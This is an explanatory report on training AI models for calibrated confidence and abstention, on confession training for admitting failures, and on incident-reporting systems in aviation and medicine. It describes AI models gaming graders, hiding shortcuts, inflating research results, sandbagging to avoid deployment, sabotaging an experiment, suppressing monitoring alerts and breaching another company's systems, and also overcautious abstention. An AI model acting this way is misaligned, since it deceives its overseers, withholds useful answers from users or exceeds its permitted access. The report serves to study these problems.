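The usual score for stated confidence is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It equals (q − v)², where q is the model's stated confidence and v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

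p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by reporting the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the loss were the distance between q and v instead of its square, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do better by overstating its confidence, because it would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

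Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole, because p(1 − p) is also zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model asked for Kalai's birthday could reply "32 June" with 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = v − (q − v)²

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

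Reporting q = p is still best, and the expected reward for doing so is now p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for reporting 70% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Guessing a birthday with 100% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.99, while the same guess with an honest confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of almost exactly zero.

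Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that the combined reward is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose the user sees the answer only if q is at least the target t, and the score is 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer scores q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one scores (1 − q²)/2. Doubling both and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² and −q², which are the two values of the combined reward, v − (q − v)². A company that doesn't know how serious an error will be for each user can therefore train on this reward and let users choose a target later.

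### Training on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, once with a binary reward and once with the combined reward. They also tested both models on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

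| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37. The binary-reward model seems to have done almost that, since its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The combined reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tests, the improvement over the binary reward was about three-quarters as large, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large.

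The comparison is a little unfair to the binary-reward model, which had never practised stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues tried telling it to analyse its uncertainty first, but its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The combined-reward model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. The analysis also takes computing power. The combined-reward model's replies averaged 249 tokens with it and 113 without it, compared with 92 for the binary-reward model.

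A company could also keep the binary reward and train a second model to predict which answers are right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, almost as good as with the combined reward, but the company would then have to run two models.

When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 73%. On other subjects, accuracy was 50.9% with the combined reward and 52.5% with the binary reward. In one variant, the model was first trained to imitate 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, this variant was better calibrated, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, perhaps because the imitation erased some of its earlier training.

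Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model, on mathematics. With the combined reward, it got 39.5% of 100 very hard problems right and had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 36.1% and 0.56 with a binary reward. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one 90% of the time. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but was more confident in the right answer only 71% of the time. GPT-5 had no special training for this test, but the result shows that a model can be weak at mathematics and still judge its own answers well.

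Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before the mathematics training and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, but this is only partly true. The model got just 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 suggests that its average confidence was still about 50%.

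Wu and colleagues also tried using a critic's prediction as the confidence score. A critic is a network that some training algorithms include to predict the reward a reply will earn. This measure transferred even less well. It had the lowest calibration error on the hard mathematics problems, 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

### Getting the weights wrong

The combined reward gives equal weight to accuracy and the Brier score. If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero.

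In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn to exploit this. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on a range of rewards. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the paper's version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
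|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy and Brier score, equal weights | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double weight on the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | about 0% | about 0% | 0% |

When the reward gave the Brier score double weight, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers on easy questions and fewer than half as many on hard ones. Towards the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost zero on another, so a developer can't assume that a reward is safe because it worked on one dataset.

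Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. All are proper scoring rules that also reward accuracy, so in theory they should produce the same well-calibrated model. In practice, the models' confidence mostly erred in the direction that the reward punished less, and models trained on accuracy alone were the most overconfident. Training with the reward that punished overconfidence most severely produced close to good calibration on one set of mathematics problems. On another, it cut accuracy on the easier problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory the reward gave the model no incentive to sacrifice accuracy.

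None of these trials included a reward for users' approval, which could easily cancel the effect. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses only 0.09 by claiming 100%. If raters' preference for a confident tone adds 0.5 to the approval reward, as in the earlier example, the model could gain more than that. When approval has a weight of 0.3 and the combined reward has a weight of 0.7, the model gains 0.15 by overclaiming and loses about 0.06. To prevent this, a company would have to make the calibration reward much stronger than the raters' preference, or have raters judge answers with the confidence removed.

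### Abstaining more without following the target

A user could state a target in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of asking for a confidence number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether existing models follow such targets. It gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule. Others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

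| Prompt | No target | Target of 50% | Target of 75% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain far more often, but raising the target from 50% to 90% did not. Without the line, the higher target made them abstain slightly less. In the worst case, for 40% of the questions, a model declined to answer at one target but answered at a higher one. A model that follows the target and has a fixed view of its chances of being right would never do this.

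The abstention rate alone reveals little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 30% chance on 50 others, and the target is 75%, so that an error loses three points. If the model abstains on the 50 hard questions, its expected score is 30 points. If it abstains on the 50 easy ones, its expected score is −90, but the abstention rate is the same. If the user lowers the target to 20%, the model should answer all 100 questions. A model that still abstains on half of them is not following the instruction, even if it abstains on the hard half.

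To follow a target, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and must compare that estimate with the target. Moon tested the comparison separately by showing the models their own answers and telling them how likely each was to be correct. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own chances, the higher target made them abstain only about three percentage points more often.

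Larger models seem to respond more to the target. The near-frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as it rose, although still not often enough. Moon's result may therefore not apply to today's best models, but it shows that an evaluation should vary the target and check both how many questions the model answers and which ones.

### Training models to follow a target

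The simplest way to reward abstention is to set a fixed penalty for errors. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. It reports that hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while a truthfulness score rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. If that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, accuracy rose from about 49% to 57%. But a quiz app and a hospital need different confidence thresholds, and with a fixed penalty each would need its own model.

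Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to handle every target. For each question, they picked a target at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The model learned to abstain more, but it did so about as often at every target. It abstained too often even at a target of zero, where it should have answered every question.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the training algorithm, GRPO, had been erasing the difference between confidence targets. GRPO has the model write several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

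| Target | Reward for a wrong reply | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 90% | −9 | −2.25 | −0.58 |

The penalty is nine times larger at the higher target, but after the division the training signal is identical whenever a group contains only two kinds of result. A group with only one kind gives no signal, and groups with all three kinds (right answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare.

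He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Without it, the penalty for an error grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high targets during training, which doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

In one trial, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with a binary reward. A 30-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy.

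The skill carried over well to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but hardly at all to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the smaller model missed its target by 38 percentage points on average, about what would happen if only 8% of its answers were right at every target. It would have scored higher by refusing every question. The larger model did no better.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a study from the same month. They trained Qwen3-14B with targets of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. Training made the model more cautious. It answered 28–46% of trivia questions, down from 79%, and errors fell from 43% of its answers to 22–31%, depending on the version. But when the target rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions it answered fell by only two percentage points.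 The same happened in a version whose reward ignored the stated target.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Terven and colleagues also left out the division, but they used the scaled-down rewards from the start. When He and colleagues did this, their model failed to distinguish the targets as well. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, and their results varied a lot between repeated runs.

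They had more success leaving the original model alone and training a separate copy to judge its answers. The system showed an answer only if the copy's estimate was above the target. Compared with a filter based on the original model's judgement, the trained copy let through more answers (30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). Each copy took about 40 minutes to train, while each reinforcement learning run took about two hours. But on questions from a different dataset, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and the system scored slightly worse than one that never answered.

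A program that compares a number with a target has an advantage over a model that makes the decision itself, because the program can't misread the target. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain at two stated targets, and at a target of 75% it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. Developers who train a model to follow targets should therefore also test it with reworded prompts.

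### Do models use their own confidence?

A model might abstain because it is unsure, or because the question looks like the kind that models are supposed to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to tell these apart. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and measured its internal confidence in each answer, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Its first-round confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the questions' difficulty, topic or wording did.

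To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because outside researchers can't alter GPT-4o's internal activity. They measured the difference between Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference from its activity as it responded to new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. With the high-confidence push, it answered nearly three times as many questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

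This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They defined a confident case as one where the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option, so the added activity may partly have pushed the model away from that option directly. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

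GPT-4o also responded to targets stated by Kumaran and colleagues, but it required too much confidence before answering. When the target was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% internal confidence. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may apply targets more accurately. But the result suggests that a model can draw on useful information about its own errors and still abstain at the wrong point.

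### Needless hedging

A model that abstains too readily withholds answers that users could have relied on. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised the model to be safe rather than sorry.

| GPT-4o's replies | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
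| With an option to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-4o avoided about 23 errors but gave up about 34 right answers. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 60%. The less cautious version would be better when little is at stake, such as in settling a friendly argument.

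Moon's models were also too cautious when their prompt included the "I abstain" line. At a target of 50%, they answered only 7% of questions. A filter that used the models' own judgements, adjusted to match their actual accuracy, answered 46% of the same questions and got 71% of those right. But when Moon adjusted the filter on one set of questions and used it on another with more obscure facts, it answered too many and, at a target of 75%, scored worse than if it had refused them all. The same method can therefore answer too few questions or too many, depending on the question set.

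The combined reward discourages needless hedging as well as overconfidence. A model that reports 60% on questions it gets right 95% of the time loses about 0.12 per question. But the reward depends on the stated number, and most chatbots express confidence to users in words. Developers would still have to turn 60% into a phrase that readers understand as 60%, which is hard because readers of different languages interpret the same hedge differently, as Terranova and colleagues found.

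Students can make the same mistake in exams that deduct points for errors. On a question with four options and a third of a point off for a wrong answer, a student who can rule out two options gains a third of a point on average by guessing. A nervous student who leaves 30 such questions blank gives up about 10 points, so the exam partly measures nerve. Weather forecasters who report a probability of rain don't face this problem, because a proper scoring rule gives them credit for an honest 50%. They also find out the next day whether it rained, and they forecast the same kind of event repeatedly. The models in these trials also did best on the kinds of questions they had trained on, but a chatbot's users may ask about anything and seldom report whether the answer was right.

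## Training trials: does rewarding models for admitting failure work?

Calibration rewards deal with answers that a model is unsure about. But a model may also have good evidence that its work falls short and leave this out of its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a recent case from Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

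Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, people had to check all of the models' work.

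Other AI-written research has similar problems. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-generated papers they examined.

Developers can try to detect a model's faults, get the model to admit them, or make them rarer. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another, since a model that admits every shortcut may still take as many as before.

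### Why one reward can favour hiding a shortcut

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a program and rewards it if the program passes its tests. The model can repair the fault or delete the test that exposes it. If the grader also reads the model's explanation, a model that admits deleting the test fails when it would otherwise have passed. Training then favours deleting the test without mentioning it.

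OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this problem. After the model answers as usual, a system message prompts it to report how well it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer.

In a hypothetical example, an answer that looks successful earns 1 point. The judge gives a point to 90% of accurate reports and 50% of false ones.

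| What the model does | One reward for everything | Separate reward for the answer | Separate reward for the report | Total of the separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Takes a shortcut and admits it | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Takes a shortcut and hides it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Hiding the shortcut earns one point more than admitting it when there is a single reward, but 0.4 less when the rewards are separate. If the developer then used the admission to take back the point for the answer, admitting the shortcut would earn only 0.9, compared with 1.5 for hiding it. But separate rewards give the model no new reason to avoid shortcuts, because an admitted shortcut earns as much as proper work.

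### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed to

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its most capable models, to write these reports. Each one lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though the counts were wrong, which could fool a grader that didn't count the words. The model admitted in its confession that it hadn't followed the instruction.

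OpenAI tested the model on datasets unlike its training data, designed to provoke hallucinations, broken instructions, scheming (covertly pursuing another goal) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading). On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to report depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its responses and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

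*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

On one test, confessions seemed to get worse. The prompt said that the model wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most cases where the confession appeared to fail, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not doing so to stay below the limit. A developer reading the confession would learn about the errors but could mistake them for a lack of ability.

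Confessions still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning. This could become important because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. But in many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning. Those tests weren't ideal for confessions, since they mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

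Barak and colleagues also proposed adding confession training to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, but in January 2026 they were still hoping to test the method on a larger scale.

### Admitting a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) taught GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors and tested whether it would then admit more serious misconduct. They generated 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the model answered correctly and confirmed its answer was true. In the other, it gave a false answer and admitted this when asked. The model learned by imitating these examples, without any reward for honesty.

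The researchers then gave the model a user's task along with a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group while choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. They later asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The original model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

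Training didn't significantly change how often the model completed its hidden objectives. It was a large gain in admission with no gain in prevention.

Lower obedience may also partly explain the result. To confess, the model had to break an instruction to keep the secret, and training lowered its general compliance with system instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but probably wasn't the main cause. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes avoiding such side effects by putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays off while the model does its normal work. The paper contrasts this with confessions, which change the model itself.

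Li and colleagues' model could also reread its hidden objective in the prompt, and a habit acquired in training may be harder to report. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery. Training them not to confess made them admit these behaviours less often, so training can suppress admissions as well as encourage them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. One control model with no implanted behaviour confessed in detail to goals that nobody had given it, so investigators need other evidence before they believe a confession.

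Researchers are trying to make such reports more reliable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training one add-on across many models with known behaviours to report those behaviours. General honesty training has had mixed results. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), it made one Qwen model slightly better at recognising its own untruthful responses but didn't help another.

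In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to flag misconduct as it happened, rather than asking about it afterwards. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of successful misconduct that went undetected from 56% to 6%, but it did not make the misconduct itself rarer.

### Do admissions survive later training?

No other laboratory seems to have published a direct repeat of OpenAI's confession experiment. But Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what happens to admissions when nothing rewards them. In their main task, the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They took small models that had already learned to report failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the training many times with different random choices. They also tested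 a larger 32-billion-parameter model, but asked for the reports in the prompt instead of training it to write them.

| Model | Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

Small models that solved about the same share of puzzles differed widely in how often they admitted failure. In another test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which affects rounding, and the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%. A company that trained a model once and checked only its accuracy would miss this variation. The figures for the largest model come from a strict automatic detector, and human-style reading of the replies gave a range of 17–100%. Smaller experiments with Gemma and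 Phi models didn't show such a large spread.

Rewarding a model directly for admitting failure can help, but only if the developer starts early enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with code, a direct reward made admissions more common while the model still wrote some. It couldn't restore them once they had disappeared, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model produces.

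Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, much like the penalty in the RLHF formula, but only on failed attempts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this roughly halved the spread in admissions between runs but somewhat reduced accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

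### Errors the model doesn't recognise

A model can't report an error it hasn't detected. If its training text contained the wrong birthday for Kalai, it might state that date confidently and then report that it had answered correctly. OpenAI found that nearly all the violations its model failed to confess came from ambiguous instructions or undetected mistakes. These failures are less worrying than deliberate concealment, but the user still gets a wrong answer and a false assurance that it's correct.

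Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that training a model to admit its answers are wrong can make it less honest. They chose hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to correctly call that answer false, most of its honesty about hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, much of that honesty returned. A developer who rewards only factually correct admissions could therefore be training the model to say things it doesn't believe.

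Recognising an error isn't always enough to make a model report it, either. In Feng and colleagues' number puzzle, telling the model that a checker had found its answer wrong didn't make its admissions more consistent, but supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. In a grid puzzle, the difficulty came earlier, because the model rarely checked its work until the researchers added examples of checking to its training. It then began to report failures.

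### When the judge can be fooled

A judge flawed enough to reward a bad answer can presumably reward a false confession too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can still earn more reward, because admitting a shortcut and pointing to the evidence is easier than inventing a convincing denial. If the judge accepts a false denial half of the time, an honest report does better as long as it is accepted more than half of the time.

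OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with false counts, so the judge became worse at spotting bad answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. Without help, the judge might miss a sentence of the wrong length, but it could check one that the confession pointed out.

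Word counts are an easy case, however. Suppose a model has tampered with a complicated experiment. The judge might accept a denial 95% of the time because the tampering is so hard to notice, but understand and accept an honest explanation only 80% of the time. Training would then favour the denial. A stronger judge would help, as would test cases in which the developer already knows about the tampering, but a model might learn to confess only in cases that resemble those tests.

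The developer also has to ask the right question. Anthropic describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an AI experiment by replacing some of the inputs with zeros. The model let the run look successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

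### From admission to prevention

OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." An example from Barak and colleagues shows why. A model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. If it can earn the confession reward either way, trying to fool the grader still earns more reward on average.

Developers can penalise shortcuts to make them rarer. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads a model's internal activity as it writes code, without asking the model anything. They used it to penalise shortcuts while training Qwen3-8B. The share of passing solutions that used shortcuts fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The starting rate was high because the prompts permitted shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, the model took them in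 only 0.9% of attempts.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that penalizing detected cheating also reduced cheating on new tasks. As the penalty increased, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

Both penalties depend on detecting the shortcut without the model's help. If a developer based the penalty on confessions, the model would again have a reason to hide its shortcuts. It would be safer to treat a confession as a report of a flaw in the task. If a model admits deleting a test, the developer can block that shortcut by making the tests read-only, and still reward the admission. Similarly, Epoch AI could score a model's method on fresh training runs that the model can't repeat. OpenAI suggests using confessions to diagnose problems during training, but its post doesn't report testing whether the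 resulting fixes reduced misconduct.

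## Incident reporting: does protecting those who disclose failures improve safety?

Companies can have a reason to hide failures if disclosure leads to punishment, just as an AI model does if it loses reward for admitting a shortcut. Governments and professions have tried to make disclosure less risky through confidentiality and limited immunity, and to make silence riskier through fines, whistleblowers and outside researchers. Aviation and medicine have decades of experience with these measures, while the first reporting rules for the most advanced AI models date from August 2025.

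### What a company can lose

What a company discloses about its failures can be used against it in legal action, as happened to OpenAI in 2026. On 21 July it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Fifteen states then demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general cited OpenAI's own later publications against it. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. In another, it reported finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

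Bad publicity can also drive customers away, and a detailed report can save rivals from having to discover a problem themselves. But silence is risky too. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July, so OpenAI's role might have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing.

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D. Hiding it costs S if the truth comes out, which has a probability of q. The company saves money by disclosing if

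D < q × S

If a company loses D = 10 by disclosing a failure and S = 30 by being caught concealing it, disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of exposure, q, is above one in three. Confidentiality and immunity lower D, fines for concealment raise S, and whistleblowers raise q. This comparison leaves out the option of not looking for failures. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose, and reporting deadlines usually start only when it discovers an incident.

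### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

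The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes.

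Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension under these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days

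The system has collected about two million reports. Denmark's experience suggests that protection greatly increases reporting. In 2001 it made reporting confidential and free of punishment for air traffic controllers, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Nearly all of the increase must have come from greater willingness to report, because Danish aviation can't have become 65 times more dangerous in a year.

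For the same reason, neither count can show whether flying became safer. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary and can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. American airline accidents became much rarer after 1976, but airlines also adopted better engines, collision warnings and crew training over the same decades. No experiment has separated the effect of reporting from the effects of these other changes.

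Reports also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 earlier close encounters between planes and helicopters there over about three years. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Despite these records, the FAA hadn't moved the helicopter route.

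### Hospitals that admit errors and offer compensation

Doctors have traditionally said little after an error, on their lawyers' advice. The University of Michigan's hospitals began doing the opposite in the early 2000s. Staff investigate an injury, tell the patient what they found, and offer an apology and compensation if the care was unreasonable. If they believe the care was sound, they explain why and defend it in court.

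*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) compared claims before and after the programme began. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani et al., 2016) studied a similar programme at the University of Illinois. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands et al., 2018) had a stronger design because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no such programme.

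| Hospitals | Incident reports | Claims | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Not studied | Fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters | Not studied |
| Illinois | Nearly doubled | Roughly halved | Not studied |
| Massachusetts | Not studied | Trend improved at some hospitals and worsened at none | Not studied |

Michigan's lawsuits fell even further, from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 encounters, and its total liability costs fell by 59%. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the study, so the programme may not have caused all of these declines. Still, the results are good evidence that admitting errors doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits.

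More incident reports and fewer claims are weak evidence that a disclosure programme has improved safety. A hospital might injure 1,000 patients a year, receive 100 incident reports and face 50 claims. A disclosure programme could double the reports and halve the claims while the hospital still injured 1,000 patients a year. Claims could fall because some injured patients accepted an explanation or an early payment instead of making a claim.

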